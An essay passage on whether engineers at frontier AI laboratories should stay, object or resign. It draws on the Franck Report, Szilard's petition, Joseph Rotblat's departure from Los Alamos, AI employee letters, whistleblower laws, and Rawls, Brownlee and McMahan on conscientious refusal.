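Anthropic defends itself much as the older chemist defended his offer to George. In the constitution for its Claude models, the company calls its position a calculated bet and argues that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less. According to Huamani (2026), the company has also said that it will put safety before speed when the two conflict.

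In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining the company to help write that kind of document. He thinks the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits justify building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), given how little anyone knows about making it safe. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else might build it anyway.

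His case for joining is that a leading company can do things outsiders can't, such as study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, set an example for the industry and give governments credible evidence of danger. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of counting on the company to do such things when they would badly damage its business.

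Carlsmith thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. By default, he says, people should expect to strengthen whatever their institution is doing, so joining a harmful one is harmful unless their own work counteracts that harm. That exception might apply to someone who writes rules for how a model behaves, but it hardly applies to Lena, whose work is part of what the laboratory is doing.

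One reader replied that the essay reads like a full justification for not taking the job, and that Carlsmith could do more good by working for an international treaty. Another answered that Carlsmith simply weighs the objections differently. The second reader is right that someone can admit an objection has force without finding it decisive. But the first raises the most important comparison, between taking the job and what Carlsmith could have done elsewhere. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about this, and he keeps the details private.

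Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, makes the opposite case about working at these laboratories in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. He thinks safety researchers can't keep up as engineers make models larger and connect them to more of the world. He argues that methods for inspecting and controlling a model also help turn it into a product, and that findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move researchers to other work, and a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

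Ellen's argument about products is strong for safety methods that make a model more obedient and therefore easier to sell, but weaker for tests that lead a company to withhold a model. His argument about appearances works only if the researchers are good at looking serious, so he would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people take the jobs, because the public would then be less inclined to trust the companies.

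80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that listed such posts on its job board, disagreed and said that even a non-safety role at a laboratory could be the best step for some readers. Another reader went further, with arguments that apply directly to Lena. He argued that someone less concerned about safety would otherwise fill the post, and that managers can dismiss a safety researcher's fears as part of the job but find it harder to dismiss an engineer's. He added that engineers may see developments that the company keeps from its safety staff.

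This is the best argument for Lena to stay, but it works only if she uses the advantages it describes. If she never raises her fears at work, her managers lose nothing by ignoring them. Ellen points out that people at three competing laboratories can all tell themselves they must move fast because others are less cautious. The reader also expects insiders to speak out once the danger is close, but Ellen thinks that would leave too little time to act.

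### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities. His work was much like Lena's. In a series of posts he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he argued that anyone who takes part in such a race should first be extraordinarily sure that no better path exists.

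Coxon had briefly tried moderation first. He chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and moved from training models to making them safer a week before he left, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). A week is too short to learn whether safety work changes anything. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", so his complaint was mostly about what the company would do later. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

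Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of this in public. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for the *alignment* of superintelligence (getting it to do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to find one (The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks wrote that current methods can nudge models towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. As far as there is a plan, he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed an open letter to that effect. He works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely.

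Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. The blogger paddo concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the disagreement had never been about the facts. That is nearly right, but one factual question remains, which is what difference each person makes by being there. All three researchers could follow the same rule, to stay only if their own work lowers the risk, and still reach different answers. Hubinger and Marks study safety, while Coxon had spent almost all his time making models more capable. Any of them could also apply the rule and be wrong about the effect of their work. Marks wrote that he *hopes* his work will help, and he can't yet know whether it will.

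The writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the replies more shocking than the resignation. A calm admission that one's employer might kill everyone can sound monstrous. But the public would have known less if the staff had stayed silent. Their agreement also made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss as one man's view. The case combined what Hirschman called exit, by a colleague who left, with what he called voice, by others who spoke up from inside.

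Coxon's resignation may even have influenced the companies. Within days the heads of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, although a run of alarming incidents over the summer had already made such an agreement more likely. Coxon had also asked other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026)). Researchers can do this without resigning, and it is close to the compromise that George never asked for.

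### Checking whether staying changes anything

Lena should be able to name a decision that went differently because she was there. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that her ordinary work adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, and that retesting each model before release would remove 0.1 points. She offsets the risk she adds if her presence makes the retest 10 percentage points more likely. If she only raises the testers' chance of winning that argument from 30% to 35%, she offsets half of it. The figures are guesses, but they suggest that a moderator whose ordinary work adds risk needs to win fairly large reductions in risk or win smaller ones fairly often.

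Both she and the chief can cheat on this check. He can concede a delay he had already planned, or let her amend the wording of a release note, as Weizsäcker amended his ministry's letter. She can take credit for a decision others would have reached anyway. She could guard against this by writing down before a meeting what she expects to happen without her, and afterwards asking someone who opposed her what changed his mind. She will still overlook some of her successes, because a manager may drop a reckless proposal if he knows she will be at the meeting.

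She also needs to set limits in advance, or her standard will slip in the way Arendt described. Lena's dated note already lists events that would make her stop improving training. The laboratory can avoid triggering those limits by calling a release a "preview", or by changing its own rules first. Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy in February 2026, according to The Next Web, and Carlsmith had warned the year before that companies can revise such policies while still following their own procedures. He also wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race, and a reader asked him what conditions would show that the time had come. Lena's own limit would be useless if it took effect too late, for instance only when a model tries to seize power. She might let herself revise a limit only while the laboratory is nowhere near it, and only after explaining the change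 to the friend who holds the note.

Freedom to speak is easier to verify. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he could publish what he liked in his own name and would need approval only for writing about his work there. He would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Such an agreement may do little good if managers stop inviting outspoken people to meetings. Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith calls bad and says it has since abandoned. A company can advertise its critics as proof of its openness, and the critics may come to feel that speaking is enough. Hubinger's and Marks's posts are good evidence that Anthropic's staff can say alarming things in public. Lena would want to know whether anyone at her laboratory had done the same and kept both their job and a say in decisions.

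Finally, she should set a date to decide again. The easiest way to cheat is to postpone the decision until after the next release, and then until after the one that follows. She also has an interest in the result because she is reviewing her own record, so she could reverse the default and leave on that date unless she can show the friend a decision she changed and a limit that held. A review held just before a large payment will tend to favour staying a little longer, so if her shares vest in June, she should hold the review in January and give notice that month if she fails it.

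## Objecting from within: the Franck Report and later employee letters

If Lena passes her review and stays, she can still tell the people in charge that they are making a mistake. Hirschman called this "voice," and it is stronger when colleagues sign the objection too. In one of the best-documented examples, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project tried in June 1945 to stop their government from dropping the atomic bomb on Japan without warning.

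### Seven scientists in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked out how to make plutonium for the bomb. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, explains that the laboratory had largely solved its main problems while Los Alamos was still racing to assemble the weapons. The Chicago staff therefore had time to discuss what the bomb would do to the post-war world, although the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

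On 2 June Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, briefed them on the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, chaired a committee with Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted the committee's report, dated 11 June, but later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

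In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But they said events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about. They believed this knowledge gave them a duty to speak, without claiming that it gave them a right to decide. They also wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but could no longer do so because the danger was so great.

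### The argument for a demonstration

The committee began by arguing that America could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists knew almost as much, French and Soviet physicists understood the basic facts, and a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.)

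Having more bombs than anyone else would not make America safe either, because an enemy could hide a few in America's largest cities and set them off together. Without an international agreement, the scientists saw no protection except scattering industry and city-dwellers across the country, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

The Franck Report argued that every nation would want an agreement to control nuclear weapons and that only mistrust could prevent one, so it mattered how the world first learned of the bomb. A government that had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted to abolish it. The report therefore proposed setting off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then the name for the countries allied against Germany and Japan. America could then offer to renounce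 the weapon and join the others in controlling it, either by rationing uranium ore or by tracking every pound mined.

The Franck Report did not rule out using the bomb after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, concludes that the scientists objected to how the government would use the bomb, not to its use. This is a fair reading of the text, but the government could hardly have obtained the approval of its allies and its own public by August 1945, so in practice the conditions came close to a refusal.

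The committee also considered what to do if no international agreement could be reached. It argued that early use of the bomb would then be even worse, because it would start the arms race sooner, and that America would do better to keep the bomb secret and lengthen its lead. This makes the committee's case against a surprise attack less dependent on hopes of international cooperation, but it also counts against the demonstration it had proposed, which would have started the race just as surely.

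### The answer from Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored both the many lives that using the bomb would probably save and the warning it would give the world about future wars. The first complaint was unfair, because the scientists had written that the loss of other nations' trust might outweigh the American lives saved.

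Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer made up the Interim Committee's scientific panel. In their reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists were divided, and advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They reached the opposite conclusion from Franck's committee, though they disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social or military problems much as that committee had.

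The panel had also changed the question. Von Hippel and Yoshida point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) that Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prepare for arms control, whereas the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Even if the panel was right about Japan, that would not answer the committee's argument about arms control.

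On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel and recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that Stimson had received the report and asked the panel for its opinion, but the museum is unsure whether he ever saw it. Kirstein cites a memorandum of 26 June, five days after the committee's decision, in which Stimson's consultant George Harrison told him that the report existed.

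### Szilard's petition and the July poll

Szilard next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. In his cover letter to colleagues (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*), he wrote that it would matter if many scientists went "clearly and unmistakably on record" as morally opposed to using the bomb, however small their chance of changing anything. He reminded them that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those Germans would have risked their lives and the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

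The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. Szilard and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer had prevented an earlier version from circulating at Los Alamos because he thought scientists should not try to influence such decisions.

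The petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and disliked Szilard. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves held it until August and an assistant of Stimson's filed it, so neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Officials later made lists of the signatories, graded them as "Important" or "Not Important", and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, but Szilard may have slightly underestimated the risks.

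Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled in July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes for five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
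| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People can cite the poll as evidence for or against the claim that the scientists supported the bombing. Of the 150 voters, 131 (87%) chose one of the first three options, which would have allowed full use in the end, but 127 (85%) chose one of the last four, which rejected the most effective military use. The dispute is over what the largest group meant by "a military demonstration in Japan". Compton had used the phrase "military demonstration" in his note on the Franck Report, apparently for a real attack. But the option also promised Japan a chance to surrender before "full use", which suggests that some voters, though the poll cannot show how many, had in mind something less than the destruction of a city.

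### What the censors removed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the Franck Report, and in May the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited, published it with changes that the censors had ordered. Wellerstein compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). The censors had reduced an estimate of the bomb's power from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand, probably because the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other cuts had no technical justification and made the first public version of the protest milder than the original. The censors removed the warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and they inked out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. In that sentence the scientists feared that other nations might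 "regard us as a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

### Why nobody acted on it

The report came too late, because the Interim Committee had agreed on 1 June, the day before Compton's briefing, that America should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers thinks Compton probably knew this and did not tell his staff. The staff believed the decision was still open when they argued about it.

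The scientists who signed the Franck Report depended on Compton to deliver their objection. He forwarded the report, criticised it in his covering note and sat on the panel that rejected it. Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall", because they could write or talk to Washington but never got any reaction. Because the project was secret, they could not go round Compton to Congress or the newspapers, and the public could not object because it did not know about the weapon.

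The committee did not threaten to stop work either. Such a threat would have been weak, since Chicago had nearly finished its part. The people who could still have delayed the bomb were at Los Alamos, where the petition did not circulate and which Joseph Rotblat had already left.

Better procedures might not have changed the result, since Compton and Oppenheimer could have read the whole report carefully and still thought that ending the war quickly mattered more. Employees can lose an argument without having been ignored. But Franck's committee had good reason to complain, because the panel had answered a different question from the one it had raised.

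### Letters from AI employees

AI employees can publish their objections. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of the thirteen anonymously. Like the Chicago scientists, they argued that they knew about dangers outsiders could not see. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They did not ask any company to slow down.

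OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. A few weeks earlier, after press reports, it had begun releasing former employees from agreements not to disparage the company. The last demand was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, is closer to the Franck Report because it concerned the speed of AI development itself. By September Sam Altman was also calling for slower progress, but it is hard to say how much the letter contributed, since the summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation added to the pressure to slow down. A company can also agree to "pacing" without changing its plans. To find out whether the plans have changed, employees could ask which training run will start later, and by how many weeks.

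Threatening to leave can work much faster. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He was back within days. The signatories had been offered other jobs and were defending their chief executive, so they risked less than employees who oppose their chief executive. But they had power that the Chicago scientists lacked, because OpenAI could not have carried on without them.

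Lena would find it much harder to collect signatures against her chief. If 50 of the 2,000 technical staff signed her letter, he could point out that 1,950 had not. Some who didn't sign might agree with her but fear for their careers, and a dozen respected names could make it easier for them to speak up. She could also combine the letter with the conditional promise considered earlier, to leave if 300 colleagues do the same, which would give him more to lose by ignoring it.

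### What whistleblower laws protect

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger in her own organisation. Many laws protect her only if she reports something illegal, so they offer her little protection when the danger is legal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring developers of frontier models from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such risks partly by their size, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

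The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include Ines, the safety researcher, but probably not Lena, who may know better than Ines what changed after the tests. Older Californian law would protect Lena if she reported a breach of the law, but the act does not protect either of them for going to a newspaper.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover Lena. It would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or a company's failure to address a substantial danger to public safety, and employers could not make them sign this protection away. Without such a law, AI employees depend on federal statutes written for other purposes. Someone who believed her company's prospectus misled investors about its safety could go to the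 financial regulator, for instance, but the law would protect her for reporting fraud rather than danger.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects former staff and contractors too, and sometimes people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach, so someone who reports a company for running a 1% risk of disaster while following the rules may not be protected. An engineer employed in San Francisco may also get little help from European law.

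All these rules deal with retaliation. Nobody dismissed Franck for his report, but the government still used the bomb. A regulator that receives Lena's warning might likewise protect her job but do nothing about the model.

### What an objection changes

On Lepora and Goodin's formula, objecting can remove shared purpose but leaves the contribution in place. With the invented scores used earlier, Lena's total was 5.4, of which only 0.9 came from wanting the laboratory to press ahead. If she comes to oppose this and says so, her total falls to 4.5. If she also studies the danger in order to write a convincing letter, her responsibility score might rise from 0.9 to 1.0, because she now understands exactly what she is helping with, and her total would then be 5.0. The scores are only illustrative, but they show why protesting does little to reduce an engineer's complicity if she keeps making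 training cheaper.

Her signature does not prove that her purpose has changed, either. She could sign because her friends did and still enjoy beating the rival laboratories. But speaking up answers Mellema's charge that people who keep silent condone a wrong. It may also reduce the wrong if the chief responds by retesting the model or delaying its release. Lena can take some credit for such a change even if she doesn't get everything she asked for.

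Szilard compared the Chicago scientists to Germans who stayed silent about crimes that others committed, but these scientists had also helped to build the weapon. Seaborg, who served on Franck's committee, had developed the first chemical process for extracting plutonium from irradiated uranium, according to von Hippel and Yoshida. Eight weeks after the committee finished its report, an American crew dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

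## Refusing and leaving: Joseph Rotblat and later departures

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He had been back in England for months when Franck's committee wrote its report in June 1945. The US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* calls him the only scientist to leave the wartime laboratory for moral reasons. *Conscientious refusal* means declining to take part in work because one judges it wrong. People can turn down a job or leave it later, as Lena would if she failed her review and resigned.

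### Why Rotblat joined and left

Rotblat, a Pole, came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He had already realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists had no business making such weapons, but he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. That August he went back to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein said he would not work on a bomb himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience.

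Germany invaded Poland days after Rotblat returned to England. He decided that Britain needed a bomb to threaten retaliation if Hitler had one, but he never meant anyone to use it. He later thought this reasoning foolish. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) argued that Hitler, facing defeat in his bunker, would probably have destroyed London whatever happened to Germany afterwards. But his original reasoning also meant that he should stop if there was no German bomb to deter.

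Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and saw how much money and labour the bomb required. He doubted that Germany could match this during the war, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. An extract from his essay, *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March, where General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Hitler, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr often came to Rotblat's room to hear the morning BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw.

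Rotblat was unhappy but did not resign until Chadwick told him, late in 1944, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. When Chadwick passed on his request to leave, the head of security produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying and of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a rule by visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission, but the agents had invented conversations on dates when he could show he was elsewhere. The head of security conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, Tola, who was still in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

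### Why his colleagues stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He remembered that some were curious and wanted to see the test before they discussed how to use the bomb. Others would wait even longer, because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and they planned to oppose its use only once there was peace. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

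Waiting for the test and then for the peace is like putting off a review until after the next release. But a scientist who had joined to deter Hitler could honestly come to believe that the bomb would shorten a different war. That was a new reason to build it, and it needed to be examined as carefully as the first. If Lena had joined her laboratory to keep it ahead of a reckless rival, she would need a new reason to stay once the rival had fallen far behind.

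Rotblat wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist. If a similar situation arose, he wrote, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way." He thought that people abandon their morals once a war begins.

### Doubts about his account

Rotblat published his reasons 40 years after he left, and some details are doubtful. In 1985 he admitted that he could not vouch for Groves's exact words. The Department of Energy quotes a later interview in which Rotblat recalls Groves saying that subduing the Russians was "the whole purpose" of the project. But in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalls Groves calling it just one of the project's purposes. The difference matters because a project with several purposes could still have been meant to deter Hitler.

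The historian Barton Bernstein questioned the accuracy of Rotblat's memory. Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, suggested that Groves might have been testing Rotblat's loyalty, which Bernstein thought possible but would not endorse. Groves certainly held the view Rotblat attributed to him. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis. The New York Review of Books reports that the remark shocked Rotblat but was not what finally made him leave.

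The date of the news about Germany is also uncertain. Rotblat told Sherwin that he heard it in October 1944, while the Department of Energy gives November. The earlier date surprised Sherwin because the American mission investigating the German project had not yet found its main evidence. Rotblat replied that Chadwick had access to earlier intelligence. This is plausible because the Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb and made no intense effort to tell their American colleagues.

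Rotblat wrote that a box with all his notes and letters from Los Alamos disappeared on a train to New York, yet an archive in Cambridge now holds many of his personal papers from there. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that the papers contradict parts of his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". Chadwick, for example, saw obvious advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Rotblat also told Sherwin that the cover story was partly true, because he really was worried about Tola, who did not survive the war.

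Rotblat may therefore have had several reasons to leave, any of which might have been enough. This makes him a less useful example of someone leaving purely on principle, though most people who resign have more than one reason.

### What a silent departure achieved

Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the bomb. He was measuring the gamma rays given off in fission, useful work that others could also do. He could not undo his earlier work, and he had probably contributed more to the bomb before he reached Los Alamos than he withheld by leaving. His experiments in Liverpool had helped to show that a bomb was feasible, and they contributed to a 1941 British report that helped persuade the Americans to go ahead.

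Rotblat's silence about why he left may have mattered more than his departure. Colleagues who were building the bomb because of Germany did not learn that he thought this reason no longer applied, and they may not have learned the news about Germany either. Sherwin recalled the physicist Philip Morrison saying that he was still looking for signs of a German project until quite late. If Rotblat had told a dozen such colleagues what Chadwick had told him, he might have started the argument that the Chicago scientists began the following June, and started it at the laboratory where it could still have delayed the weapon.

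Speaking out would have been a serious risk for Rotblat. Security agents already suspected him of spying, and he would have been disclosing secret intelligence in wartime. Even though he stayed silent, the accusation kept him from returning to the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. It is hard to say he had a duty to risk prison for a warning that might have changed nothing.

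Even after the war ended, Rotblat kept his reasons from the public for four decades. He told Sherwin that he had not felt like talking about this part of his life, and he wrote the essay only when an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him. In *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, Mitchell (2023) recalls that in 1985 he had never heard of Rotblat, even though he was editing a leading antinuclear magazine. During those decades, scientists who wondered whether anyone had left a weapons project on principle could not look to Rotblat as an example.

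Rotblat's later work achieved far more than his departure did. After Hiroshima he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medicine, though he stayed in academic nuclear physics until 1950, when he joined a London hospital's medical college. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

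### Refusing before the work begins

Lise Meitner refused to join the bomb project. She and her nephew Otto Frisch had given the first physical explanation of fission in 1939. When the British invited her to join their team in 1943, she was a refugee in Stockholm, isolated and short of equipment, and the work would have reunited her with friends. She said she would have nothing to do with a bomb, but Frisch went to Los Alamos. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born as another leading physicist who would have no part in the project.

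Meitner gave up a good opportunity, but she didn't have to justify years of work or persuade a security officer to release her. Refusing early also makes the motive clearer, because nobody has to wonder whether the person quit over salary or a quarrel. But someone who refuses at the start knows less about the project than Rotblat did after Groves's remark, and so is more likely to turn down work that would have been harmless.

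The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused in public. During the war he had studied how to predict an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. Afterwards a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a report, and he declined. The *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that Hiroshima had shown that sharing scientific information was not always innocent, and said he would not publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

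Wiener admitted that the researcher could get the report elsewhere, so refusing to send it protected nobody. But other scientists could read his reasons and decide whether to follow him, which Rotblat's colleagues could not do. Wiener also went further than most refusers by promising to withhold future work. This promise is hard to keep because mathematicians often cannot tell how a theorem will be used. Lena would find it easier to keep, since she knows who uses methods for training large models.

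### Refusal and protest

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes conscientious refusal from civil disobedience. People who commit civil disobedience openly break a law to persuade the majority that a law or policy is unjust, appealing to principles of justice they think the majority shares. Someone who conscientiously refuses disobeys an order because her conscience forbids obeying it. She need not hope to change anyone's mind, and she may have religious reasons that most people reject. If she hides her refusal from the authorities, Rawls calls it *conscientious evasion*.

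An engineer who resigns breaks no law, so neither of Rawls's main terms fits her exactly, but the difference in purpose still matters. If she only wants to stop taking part, she succeeds by leaving. If she also wants the project to change, she must give reasons that other people can accept, and she may fail even if she is right. Rotblat was not evading his superiors, since they knew why he was leaving, but his departure could not work as a protest because his colleagues did not know his reasons.

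In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee argues that someone who really holds a moral conviction tries to act consistently with it, judges other people by it as well as herself, doesn't dodge the consequences, and is willing to explain it to others. On this view, a protester who speaks out often has a better claim to respect than an objector who only wants a private exemption, although quiet objectors are usually thought to be more sincere. Brownlee also distinguishes conviction, which can be sincere even when it is vile, from conscience, which involves being responsive to what morality really requires.

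Her test rightly raises doubts about an engineer who resigns over the risk of extinction and takes the same job at a rival a month later. It seems too strict for people who keep quiet to protect their families or because the law forbids them to speak. Rotblat did poorly at explaining himself, but he changed his career and campaigned for the rest of his life, and those actions are better evidence of his conviction than a well-written resignation letter would have been.

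### Whether leaving is a right or a duty

Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) makes the stronger demand that soldiers judge a war for themselves and refuse to fight if it is unjust. On the traditional view, they may fight for their country even in an unjust war, as long as they obey the rules of combat, because responsibility for the war lies with its leaders. McMahan rejects this view because the people a soldier kills in an unjust war have usually done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and an order from his government cannot remove that right.

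One objection is that soldiers lack the information to judge whether their war is just, and that an army would collapse if every private decided for himself which wars to fight. McMahan accepts that ignorance and threats often reduce a soldier's blame, but denies that they usually make fighting permissible. At most one side in a war can be in the right, and often neither is, so a soldier has reason to doubt his cause even before he looks at the details.

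Lena has fewer excuses than a conscript. Nobody will imprison her for leaving, she has had time to read the evidence, and delaying her laboratory's next release would not leave any country undefended. But unlike a soldier who knows whom he has killed, she contributes to a small risk that depends on many other people's choices, so McMahan's argument applies to her only if exposing people to that risk wrongs them.

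It helps to separate three claims about leaving:

- **She has a right to leave.** Nobody may force her to keep working on something she thinks is wrong, even if she is mistaken about it.
- **She has a duty to leave.** This follows if her work makes her complicit and nothing she does by staying justifies it.
- **Leaving is more than her duty.** This is true if her work is permissible, or if leaving would require a sacrifice that morality doesn't demand of anyone.

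Resigning can be a duty even when few people do it, so its rarity alone doesn't make everyone who resigns a hero. If a Los Alamos scientist's only justification for building the bomb was fear of Germany, he had as much reason as Rotblat to stop when that fear ended.

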